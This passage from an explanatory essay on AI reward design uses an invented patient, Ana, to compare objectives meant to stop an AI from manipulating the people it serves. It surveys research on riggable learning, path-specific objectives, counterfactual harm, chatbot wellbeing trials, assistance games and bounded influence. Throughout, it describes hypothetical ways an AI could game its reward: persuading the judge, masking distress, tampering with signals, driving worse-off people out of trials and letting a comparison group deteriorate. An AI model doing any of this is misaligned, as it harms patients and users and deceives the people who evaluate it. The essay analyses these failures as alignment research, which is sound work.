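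Suppose Ana wants either the least suffering over the year or the easiest week. The designers think the two are equally likely, and her sister will write down which it is. If the AI can talk the sister into writing "easiest week", the process is riggable. If the AI can only swap the two answers on the form, each answer still comes up half the time, so the process is unriggable. But if the AI swaps them, it learns the wrong wish in every case, and it has a reason to do so if the wrong wish is easier to satisfy. Only an uninfluenceable process rules this out.

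Rigging can be even more harmful. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues show that an AI may choose an action that is certain to do worse by every standard it is considering, just to push its learning in a convenient direction. It might give Ana both a harder week and more suffering over the year if this made her sister more likely to write the answer it preferred.

The drawback of an uninfluenceable process is that its designers have to settle a lot in advance. If the AI learns by "asking a parent", they need to define both "asking" and "parent", so that the AI can't count a leading question as asking or pick a more agreeable parent. For Ana, they would have to fix who asks her, what they ask and when. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to correct later.

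### Ignoring effects that run through the mind

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) fits many of these proposals into one framework based on causal diagrams. In Ana's case, one path runs from the AI's action to her body, and from her body to her verdict. Treatment earns a good score through this path. A second path runs from the action to her values, and from her values to her verdict, and RECONCILE earns its score through this one. An arrow also runs from her body to her values, since a year of pain can change what someone cares about.

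According to a theorem that Farquhar and colleagues build on, a diagram allows an incentive to control Ana's values only if some path leads from the action through her values to the reward. The designers therefore train the AI on an altered diagram, in which they have removed the arrows into her values from the action and from her body. In simplified form, action $a$ earns

$$R\big(S_a, Z_{\bar{a}}\big)$$

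where $S_a$ is the state of her body after the action and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the set of values she would have had after some default action $\bar{a}$, such as doing nothing. If the designers set $Z_{\bar{a}}$ to her values at the start, this resembles initial reward. If they predict how her values would have developed under a default policy, it resembles natural shifts reward.

The AI can still change Ana's values in the real world, but it has no incentive to, because doing so earns it no reward. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1, and taking the short path would earn 10 if it were clear. An ordinary reward-maximizing robot pushes the person into the river for the reward of 10. If the designers have the robot plan as though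 the person will stay on the path whatever it does, pushing earns nothing, so it takes the long path.

If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same robot takes the short path, and this reward gives it no reason to pull them out. An AI with no incentive to affect Ana's values also has no incentive to calm her fear of treatment, which is one of the most useful things a doctor could do. If treatment requires her consent, the AI will plan as though she will stay as afraid as she would have been without its influence, and may conclude that treatment isn't available.

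Whether removing the incentive is enough depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that side effects that nobody aims at are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut however much someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already hear arguments from many directions.

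Their own experiment shows what happens without stability. They simulated recommender systems that earned a reward for each click. The simulated users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Training treated users' tastes as something the systems should not influence, but allowed the systems to build loyalty. Three ways of estimating users' default tastes all reduced drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The simulation was simple and assumed that people come to like what they see, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect in real users.

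Carroll and colleagues respond to this problem by defining incentives more broadly. An objective creates an incentive to influence someone if every best policy changes how the person's evaluations develop compared with doing nothing, even as a side effect. An AI rewarded only for acting at random could therefore have such an incentive. This stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, but it seems the more useful test for someone like Ana, who will talk to the AI every day and may not care whether its influence on her is a side effect.

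### The Ana who never exists

Before the AI does anything, Ana is afraid of treatment. If it left her alone, a year of pain would change her mind. Here is a fresh set of invented scores from 0 to 10:

| Option | Ana before any action | Uninfluenced Ana a year on | Suffering over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREAT | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| MASK | 6 | 4 | 60 |
| RECONCILE | 1 | 2 | 80 |
| WAIT | 3 | 1 | 90 |

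The earlier Ana and the uninfluenced Ana both reject RECONCILE, which won easily when the judge was the Ana it had persuaded. But an AI that follows the earlier Ana chooses MASK, and she suffers three times as much as she would with treatment. An AI that follows the uninfluenced Ana chooses TREAT. The constrained objective protects her views most strictly, but under it the AI probably has to choose WAIT, which leaves her with the most pain. This is because treatment would cure her fear in weeks, when it would otherwise have faded over a year, and that counts as changing her development.

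Natural shifts reward depends on more than the verdict at the end of the year, because the judge, Ana, changes during the year. If her scores moved steadily from one column to the other and the designers averaged them over the year, TREAT would win by 6.5 to 5. If they averaged over a period shorter than about seven months, MASK would win, because the scores Ana gave while frightened would have too much weight.

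The main strength of both the earlier and the uninfluenced judge is that they resist judge influence. The AI can spend a year persuading the actual Ana without raising its reward. This protection is weaker if the designers choose a late cutoff or keep moving it forward. If Ana has already spent months talking to the AI when they record her views, the AI has partly shaped the "earlier" Ana. An "uninfluenced" Ana is free only of this AI's influence, and other chatbots, advertisers and relatives may all have shaped her.

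Signal tampering is still possible, as it is with a reflective judge. If the uninfluenced Ana saw only the actual Ana's relaxed face, she might give MASK 8 instead of 4. She is a worse judge than Ana's later self in this respect, because she never felt the pain and so can't correct the score by remembering it.

Estimation error is much more serious for the uninfluenced Ana than for the earlier one, because the designers can ask the earlier one. If their model underestimates how much the year would have changed her and moves her only a quarter of the way from the first column to the second, MASK beats TREAT by 5.5 to 5.25. Nobody can check the prediction for Ana herself without leaving her in pain for a year. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, even experiments can't identify such effects without further assumptions, although simulations can.

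The designers could learn from other patients whom the AI never met. Carroll and colleagues describe a method like this, which assumes that people in the same cognitive state judge things alike and that their views change in the same way. With enough varied patients, the predictions might be accurate on average. But an AI that searches for high scores will look for options whose predicted scores are too high. Suppose it can offer 100 versions of MASK that each deserve a 4, and the prediction errors are independent and typically two points. The version with the highest predicted score would then get about 9, the same as TREAT.

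Even a perfect prediction might be the wrong standard. The uninfluenced Ana is a good judge in this example because she came to want treatment after a year of pain. Another patient might have got used to the pain over that year and decided that nothing could be done. His uninfluenced self would give WAIT a high score, and an AI that followed that score would leave him suffering without having persuaded him of anything.

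## Wellbeing compared with what would have happened otherwise

A patient who has got used to his pain may approve of an AI that does nothing, but he would still suffer less if someone treated him. Counterfactual wellbeing ignores his verdict and measures how much better he fares than he would have fared under a stated alternative. If $W(a)$ is how well a person fares when the AI takes action $a$, and $b$ is the alternative, the AI's reward is the gain

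$$G(a) = W(a) - W(b)$$

Judging outcomes by the preferences of the uninfluenced self also depends on what would have happened without the AI. That approach uses the person as they would have been in that scenario as the judge, whereas this one uses the scenario only to estimate a baseline level of wellbeing to subtract from the actual level.

The designers still have to decide what $W$ measures. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that a woman in labour can be in great pain and extremely happy, so measuring only her pain would badly misrepresent her wellbeing that day. Ana's case is simpler because her pain doesn't benefit her, so $W$ can be minus her suffering over the year.

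### What to compare Ana with

The usual alternative is the no-action baseline, which for Ana is WAIT. Her true gains come from her suffering over the year, but a camera could supply only the gains in the last column:

| Action | Gain over WAIT in suffering over the year | Gain over WAIT in distress shown this week |
|---|---|---|
| TREAT | 70 | -1 |
| MASK | 30 | 5 |
| RECONCILE | 10 | 3 |

An AI rewarded for the true gains chooses TREAT, but it chooses MASK if the gains are calculated from the camera's measurements, because subtracting one inaccurate measurement from another still gives an inaccurate result.

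As with rewarding improvement, subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change the AI's choice for a single patient, but it matters when the AI can affect which patients it gets. Without the subtraction, the AI could earn a high reward by looking after people who would have been fine anyway. Subtracting the baseline means the AI earns the most from patients whose untreated suffering the designers overestimate. If they expect a man to suffer 90 points untreated and he would really have suffered 30, the AI can earn 60 by leaving him alone.

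Another comparison is with what Ana would report if the masking were lifted but her pain stayed the same. Under MASK she shows 1 point of distress this week. Suppose she would show 4 if the drug still dulled her pain but no longer relaxed her face. The drug is then hiding 3 points, and a corrected measure would use the 4. That still gives MASK a gain of 2 over WAIT, ahead of TREAT's -1, because one week is too short to show what treatment does. The correction is also hard to apply to RECONCILE, where lifting the mask would mean undoing the AI's persuasion.

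### The counterfactual account of harm

Many philosophers define harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. On the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015) defends in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if she would have been better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, meaning the world most like ours apart from the missing event. None of the AI's options leaves Ana worse off over the year than doing nothing would, so on this account a rule against harming her would permit a year of MASK.

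Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. When outcomes can be listed, the harm done by action $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$ is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\, \max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is a default action that the designers choose, $y^*$ is an outcome the person might have had under it, and $U$ is the person's utility. The formula adds up how much better off the person might have been, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero. A matching formula measures benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected gain over the default.

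Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive with either treatment. But treatment 1 saves 30 people who would have died and harms nobody, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived. The researchers say doctors prefer treatment 1, but an AI that counts only survivors would rate the two equally.

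Their remedy is to subtract $\lambda h$ from the person's utility, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the AI avoids harm. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. This caution can lead to more deaths. A third treatment that cured 85% of patients and killed 15% would score 0.775, so the AI would choose treatment 1, and five more patients in every 100 would die than with the third treatment. A patient who only wants to survive would reasonably object to that choice.

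The loss of benefit was much smaller in a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Lowering the dose slightly from the one with the greatest average effect cut the expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%.

Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only what happened will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the AI retrains. Such objectives include rewards learned from human feedback. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. The theorem guarantees that such a change exists but doesn't show how likely it is.

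### Robbers, golf clubs and baselines

The simple comparison faces the preemption problem. If a thief steals a man's golf clubs a moment before a second thief would have taken them, the comparison implies that the first thief hasn't harmed him, since he would have lost the clubs anyway. It likewise implies that RECONCILE does Ana no harm if some other chatbot would have talked her out of treatment, and the maker of that chatbot could offer the same excuse.

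If one thief takes $1 from a man and thereby prevents another from taking $2, the first theft seems harmful. Richens and colleagues suggest ignoring the first thief's effect on the second and comparing only the direct results. But they also describe a case with the same causal structure, in which someone painlessly shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. Ignoring the effect on the torturer would make the shooting a harm, though many people would say it was not. The causal structure therefore can't determine which effects to leave out, and somebody has to make a moral judgement.

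It can also be hard to tell harm from a failure to benefit. In a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed him. Hanna accepts that Batman did harm Robin, though only a little, and thinks we resist saying so because we tend to reserve the word "harm" for wrongdoing. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) treats whether a harm exists and who is responsible for it as separate questions.

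Richens and colleagues distinguish harming from failing to help by the choice of default action. The default for a friend is to keep their golf clubs, because they have no duty to give them away, but the default for a shop clerk whose customer has already paid is to hand the clubs over. Similarly, a doctor who ignores clinical guidelines by doing nothing harms the patient, while a passing stranger who does nothing only fails to help.

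Ana's AI is more like the doctor. If standard care means TREAT, MASK harms her by 40 points, RECONCILE by 60 and WAIT by 70, whereas MASK benefits her by 30 if the default is WAIT. I think standard care is clearly the better baseline for her, but there is no agreed standard of care for a chatbot that people ask about their marriages. The baseline is easier to choose for tools that assist experts. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert who uses a decision aid with the same expert working alone, and looks for settings that keep the average harm below a chosen limit.

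*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when another action could have led to a better one. If the level for Ana were 30 points of suffering, MASK would count as harm because TREAT was available. Richens and colleagues object that this definition counts merely failing to help as harm. That may be acceptable for an AI whose job is to help, but its designers would still have to justify setting the level at 30.

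There may also be no fact about how Ana would have fared otherwise. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022), Peet and Pitcovski argue that if physical processes involve chance, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals an event's value for a person could range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Without treatment, Ana might have recovered by luck, or she might have got much worse. This is a serious problem for saying exactly how the AI affected her. It matters less for a reward, because designers with good estimates of the probabilities can average over the ways her year might have gone.

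### What a randomized trial can recover

Ana's gain is the difference between her outcomes under two options, but she gets only one option, so nobody can observe both outcomes. Comparing her before and after doesn't solve this, because she might have changed anyway. For instance, in the five-day trial reported in *Tailored to you*, people's sense of closeness to a chatbot depended more on repeated contact than on whether the chatbot was personalized. Without the ordinary chatbot for comparison, the researchers might have attributed the change to personalization.

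Randomization avoids this problem for groups. If patients are assigned to an option at random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else. With enough patients, the difference in average outcomes then estimates the average gain, but not which patients gained. In the earlier example, trials of treatments 1 and 2 would give the same result, with 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients surviving. From those figures alone, the share of patients who would have died with the treatment but lived without it could be anything from 0% to 20%.

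An average gain of zero is even less reassuring. If half of patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it, the treatment may have had no effect, or it may have saved half of the patients and killed the other half. The share it killed could be anywhere from zero to half. *What's the Harm?* (2022) develops ways to narrow such ranges using what is known about each patient, but these methods usually can't reduce them to a single number.

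### Two trials of AI conversation

Two overlapping teams from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published randomized trials of how AI conversations affect people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied a month of regular use. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied a single conversation and its effects a few weeks later.

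| | Kirk and colleagues | Luettgau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,028 UK adults | 2,302 UK adults |
| Contact with the AI | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | 20 minutes, once |
| Main comparison | Warm, friendship-seeking AI against cold, formal AI | Personal advice against a chat about hobbies |
| Last measurement | After four weeks | After two to three weeks |
| Lasting difference in wellbeing | None found | None found |

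Kirk and colleagues made five versions of one model, ranging from cold to warm, by adjusting its internal activity. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions also improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, though this effect faded too. A company that chose its chatbot after one session would have overestimated how much people would like the warm one later.

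Attachment did not fade in the same way. People's sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew over the month. But scores on questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warm and cold versions, with a 95% interval from -0.05 to 0.05. Loneliness and social connection showed no clear difference either. This is good evidence that warmth made people want more of the AI without making them better off, at least over a month.

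The trial also shows how much the result depends on the baseline. It randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotions or politics with an AI, and after a month the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional group did no worse than people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, while the political group did better than them. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations did not directly harm people, who instead missed out on a benefit. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

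In the other trial, 75.6% of those who received personal advice from GPT-4o later reported following it. Right after the conversation, the advice group felt slightly worse than people who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up, and neither group showed a lasting gain. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each condition got markedly worse on short tests of depression or anxiety. It is impossible to tell whether the AI caused any particular person's decline.

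People who followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than people who ignored it. The same pattern appeared, if anything more strongly, among people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies, so it doesn't prove that the advice worked. Perhaps people who were ready to change something in their lives were both more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better.

Neither trial had a randomized group that didn't talk to an AI, so they can't show whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one. Most participants were not in crisis, and the models date from 2024. A purpose-built product may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app called Flourish on students at several institutions and found improvements in positive mood and very small improvements in loneliness and belonging.

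### How an AI could game the average

None of these systems had trained on the trial's results. If one had, its reward would have depended on questionnaires, and an AI that talks to people every day can change how they answer. Suppose a trial asks patients to rate their suffering over the year on Ana's scale. Those who waited give an honest 90, and those whom the AI treated give 20, for a gain of 70. Patients under RECONCILE suffer 80 points, but if the AI has taught them to call ordinary pain "nothing", they might report 15. RECONCILE's measured gain would then be 75. Randomization doesn't prevent this, because the AI's persuasion really does lower the reported scores, even though it doesn't reduce suffering.

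An AI could also drive out the people who are worst off, much as it could pester unhappy patients until they stopped giving verdicts. Those who remained would then look better off than the comparison group, although the AI had helped nobody. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but they would stop being similar once the worst-off people left one of them.

The standard protection is to count everyone in the group they started in, however little they used the product, as the researchers did with Flourish. That removes the reward for making people quit, provided someone else can still reach them for the last questionnaire. Even a few missing answers matter when effects are small. Luettgau and colleagues had excellent retention, at about 95%. But on a 100-point scale, losing 5% of each of two groups leaves a 10-point range for the difference between their averages if nothing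 is known about those who left. The true uncertainty is probably far smaller because people dropped out at similar rates in every condition, but an AI rewarded on the difference would have a reason to make those rates unequal.

The AI can also raise its reward by making the comparison group worse off. MASK earns 30 points because untreated patients' suffering is 90. If the same AI manages the waiting list and lets those patients deteriorate until their suffering reaches 140, MASK earns 80 points without helping anyone more. Subtraction creates this problem, since a reward based only on the treated patients would give the AI no reason to harm the others.

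### Follow-ups as a training signal

Anderson and colleagues propose asking willing users of their optional wellbeing mode how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, then to train models once researchers have validated the measures. The questions could come from established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers several aspects of flourishing, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Developers would add measures specific to the user's decision or goal.

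Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. The second uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole courses of events and ranks those that end in less regret or more clarity higher. The researchers acknowledge that a predictive model only spreads a distant reward over earlier replies, and that someone must still specify the right goal.

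These follow-ups, like a hindsight verdict, would probably detect MASK but could miss RECONCILE, because if Ana has come to accept her pain, she may be satisfied with her life and regret nothing. To detect RECONCILE, the designers would again need a record from before the AI talked to her showing that she wanted less pain.

A follow-up score measures how a user is doing later, but without a comparison group, researchers can't tell how much of this is due to the AI. Judged by follow-ups alone, the advice in Luettgau and colleagues' trial would have seemed to help the people who followed it. Asking only willing users can also bias the results, because people who feel worse may be less likely to answer. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be biased and sparse, but reply that companies already train on engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits.

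A randomized comparison would supply the missing baseline, but it needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions of a chatbot, a developer would need about 6,300 people per version, or somewhat fewer after adjusting for how they felt at the start. A large company could do this for a few versions a year but not for every reply, so everyday training would still rely on signals that are easier to collect, which are proxies the AI can learn to exploit.

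### Withdrawal tests and independent measures

Temporarily withdrawing the AI's help can show whether it was only masking distress. Suppose that at the end of the year Ana shows 1 point of distress under TREAT, 1 under MASK and 3 under RECONCILE. When the AI withdraws, her distress stays at 1 under TREAT because she has recovered, but rises to 6 under MASK. Under RECONCILE it stays at 3 because she keeps her new opinion whether or not the AI is there. The test therefore detects the effect of the drug but not that of the persuasion.

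The jump is also hard to interpret. Stopping a painkiller that really relieved her pain would cause one too, as would stopping insulin for someone with diabetes. Getting worse without something can mean that it was hiding a problem, that it was helping, or that the person had come to depend on it.

Kirk and colleagues' results are the closest evidence on this for chatbots. Sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, twice the odds among people who had talked to it once. Yet a month of warm conversation had not improved their health compared with cold conversation. A developer who took distress at parting as proof of benefit would have been wrong, and an AI rewarded for that distress would learn to make parting painful. Penalizing the distress would instead favour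 help that hides problems for longer and discourage care that people need every day. Withdrawing help is more useful as an occasional check on a few patients, supervised by doctors, than as part of the reward.

Several measures help more than one if they fail for different reasons, because an AI would have to distort all of them at once. MASK distorts the evidence from a camera but not from a private pain diary, and RECONCILE may distort both but not a scan that shows an untreated condition. Adding more questionnaires protects less than it seems to, because the same person fills them all in. Kirk and colleagues merged their scales for depression, anxiety and wellbeing into one score because the three were so closely correlated, and an AI that changed how people describe their lives could shift all three. A doctor can examine Ana's condition, but there is no scan for loneliness or grief. Independent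 evidence of those would have to come from things like how often someone sees friends or gets to work, which an AI may also be able to influence.

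## Designs that try to remove the incentive

Independent measures make a reward harder to game, but an AI rewarded according to them still has a reason to influence them. Some researchers have tried to remove that reason with designs that give several versions of a person a veto, treat the person's goal as unknown, limit how far the AI may change people, reward what people are able to do, or replace the score with a standard written in words. Each design addresses a different step in the argument that anchoring the reward to something new only changes which proxy the AI can game.

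### A veto for every version of Ana

Carroll and colleagues propose comparing the AI with its own absence. Under their rule, the AI may follow a policy $\pi$ only if every evaluator considers it at least as good as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the average total score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to everything that happens under policy $\pi$. If several policies pass, the AI should pick a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one evaluator and at least as good for the rest.

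The rule is meant to stop the AI from gaining by influencing its judge. Making one version of Ana more lenient doesn't help the AI if the other versions can still say no. The rule allows the AI to change her mind only if all the versions would welcome the change. Path-specific objectives, by contrast, give the AI no credit even for changes that all of them want.

The earlier examples supply four verdicts on Ana's options:

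| Option | Before any action | After the balanced briefing | A year later | Uninfluenced, a year on | Suffering over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREAT | 4 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 20 |
| MASK | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 60 |
| RECONCILE | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 80 |
| WAIT | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 90 |

An option has to score at least as high as WAIT in every column. RECONCILE fails because, before the AI acted, Ana gave it 1 and gave WAIT 3. No other column rules it out, so her protection against persuasion depends entirely on those earlier scores. They are the easiest scores to get, since the designers only have to ask her.

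TREAT and MASK both pass, so the rule doesn't determine which one the AI should pick. Three of the four verdicts favor TREAT, but the frightened Ana in the first column prefers MASK, and the rule doesn't let a majority override her. An AI could therefore follow the rule and still leave her with 60 points of suffering. Adding up the scores would favor TREAT by 30 to 17, but the AI could then gain by raising any one score.

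This version of the rule is lenient because the designers chose the four judges. Carroll and colleagues give a veto to every cognitive state that some policy could produce, including the Ana whom RECONCILE would create. In the earlier table of later selves, she scored WAIT at 6, TREAT at 5 and MASK at 4, so she would veto TREAT and MASK, leaving only WAIT. Ana then suffers 90 points because of objections from a version of her that would exist only if the AI had persuaded her.

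The rule therefore becomes more restrictive as the AI becomes more persuasive, because every new version of Ana it could produce gets a veto. The designers can avoid this by excluding some versions, but then they are again deciding whose judgement counts, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Inaction is also the only policy that passes in the examples of Bob and Diana, because natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy content and tired Diana vetoes the nudges to exercise. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in real situations too. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative. They suggest that if nothing the AI could do would pass, the designers should ask whether to build the AI at all. That suggestion is reasonable for a system that shows people conspiracy content, but less reasonable for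 one that could have treated Ana.

Changing the baseline doesn't help much. If each option has to match standard care, and standard care means TREAT, then only TREAT passes under the four verdicts in the table. A baseline always matches itself, so the rule has just returned the option the designers chose as the baseline.

Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designers know how every evaluator would score every policy. In practice, the designers would have to estimate most of these scores, and the AI could look for policies that every estimate overrates. Such policies are harder to find than ones that a single estimate overrates, as long as the estimates don't share errors.

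### Treating Ana's goal as unknown

In an assistance game, the AI's reward depends on a goal that only the person knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016. The AI starts with a probability for each goal the person might have, treats what the person says and does as evidence, and chooses the action that is best on average given its beliefs. The AI still estimates the goal, but its reward depends on the goal itself rather than the estimate, so it gains nothing by making the estimate look better.

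For example, suppose the AI thinks Ana is equally likely to want the least suffering over the year or the easiest possible week. The table shows how well each option would satisfy her, with new invented scores:

| Option | If she wants the least suffering over the year | If she wants an easy week |
|---|---|---|
| TREAT | 7 | 1 |
| MASK | 3 | 9 |

If the AI asks her and she answers truthfully, it can choose TREAT in the first case and MASK in the second, for an average of 8. If it instead persuaded her to answer "an easy week" regardless of what she wants, an AI that accounts for its own influence would learn nothing from that answer. Its best guess would then be MASK, which averages 6, so it does better by asking a neutral question.

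This result holds more generally. If $a$ is the AI's action, $o$ is what it then observes and $\theta$ is the person's goal, a consistent set of probabilities satisfies

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, P(\theta \mid o, a) = P(\theta)$$

The learning is unriggable, meaning the AI can't expect to shift its beliefs towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. This requires that the AI's action has no effect on the goal, and that the AI takes its own action into account when it interprets the evidence.

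A misspecified model can bring back the AI's motive to steer Ana's answer. Suppose one part of the AI has learned that a certain way of asking always gets the answer "an easy week", while another part treats every answer as sincere. The AI then expects that asking this way will make it certain Ana wants an easy week, and that it will earn 9 by choosing MASK. It expects only 8 from a neutral question, so it steers her answer. MASK's true average is still 6, and if Ana wanted the least suffering over the year, she gets 3 instead of 7. The same mistake could lead an AI to give her a drug that relaxes her face and then take the relaxed face as evidence that she feels better.

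A different problem arises if the true goal isn't among those the AI considers. Perhaps Ana mainly wants to keep painting. If each thing she does is 1.5 times as likely under "an easy week" as under the other goal the AI considers, then after 20 observations it will put the odds at more than 3,000 to 1 in favor of an easy week. It then has almost no reason to ask her anything else, and in effect maximizes a fixed and mistaken reward.

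RECONCILE violates the requirement that the AI's action not affect the goal. An AI that assumes Ana's goal is fixed would interpret her new acceptance as evidence of what she had wanted all along. The designers could let the goal change, but then they would have to say which version the AI should serve. If they choose whatever she wants at the time, they return to the real-time reward that led Bob to become a conspiracy theorist.

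The main drawback of an assistance game is that someone has to supply the model connecting goals to behavior. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that such games require that a true utility function exists and that the AI can identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the AI can't identify it from behavior alone. If the model is good and the person's goals are fairly stable, an assistance game does seem to remove the motive for signal tampering. It offers much less protection against an AI that can change what the person wants.

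### Limits on how far the AI may change her

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, so designers should regulate the influence instead of trying to prevent it. They describe a person's preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. In their framework, the AI tries to increase an estimate of the person's wellbeing within five constraints, which they call meta-preferences. Applied to Ana, the constraints pull in different directions:

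| Constraint | What it requires | What it means for RECONCILE |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The four layers mostly agree | Favors it, if Ana stops wanting relief altogether |
| Reflective endorsement | The person at the end doesn't clearly prefer another available course | Allows it |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have taken them | Blocks it if the limit is tight |
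| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | Blocks the claim that her pain is normal |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | Probably blocks it while the AI is unsure |

The endorsement constraint judges the whole course of events $\tau$ from the person's final preference state $\theta_T$, and limits how dissatisfied that person may be:

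$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to measure dissatisfaction. One simple measure is the gap between Ana's score for the option she got and her score for the best available one. In the table of later selves, the Ana who received MASK scores it at 4 and TREAT at 8, so her dissatisfaction is 4. It is 5 for WAIT and 0 for both TREAT and RECONCILE. RECONCILE gets a 0 because the persuaded Ana thinks she got the best option. An AI can therefore meet this constraint either by finding out what Ana will approve of or by changing what she will approve of.

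Endorsement rules out MASK and WAIT, and the veto, with the four chosen judges, rules out RECONCILE. Using both would leave only TREAT, but the AI could get around this by combining two options. It could give Ana MASK and spend the year persuading her that treatment would have been worse. The final Ana would be satisfied, and her other versions would also accept the plan as long as the persuasion lowered their scores for MASK by no more than two points.

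Bounded influence is meant to prevent this kind of persuasion. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance $d$ between the person's average preference state under the AI's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

One limit applies to this distance at each moment, and another to its sum over time. Both limits restrict the size of a change, whether or not it is good. Suppose that, without the AI, Ana's fear of treatment would fade steadily from 10 to 0 over twelve months, but TREAT removes it within the first month. TREAT's monthly distances then add up to 55. If RECONCILE makes her care 4 points less about her own comfort for the whole year, its total is 48. A limit strict enough to block RECONCILE would therefore also block TREAT.

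The choice of baseline can fix this. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and the designers could similarly compare Ana's AI with an ordinary doctor. Curing her fear through treatment would then hardly count as influence. But this again requires the designers to know already what good care looks like.

The formula also has a loophole, because it compares averages. If an AI tossed a coin to decide whether to make Ana much more stoical or more anxious by the same amount, her average preference state would stay the same, and the formula would measure no influence. Carroll and colleagues avoid this in their own constraint by comparing the full range of ways a person might develop, but this makes it even more restrictive.

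The epistemic constraint looks the most useful for Ana, but like a good briefing, it addresses only the factual error in RECONCILE. It also requires someone to measure what she believes, while the other constraints require measuring what she prefers. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the AI can only infer her beliefs and preferences from what she does and says. The design therefore moves the proxies from the reward into the constraints, where an AI looking for the best permitted policy can still exploit their errors.

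Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and leave the tolerances, distance measures and baselines to later work. They also accept that staying close to a no-intervention baseline can be wrong when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction.

### Rewarding what people are able to do

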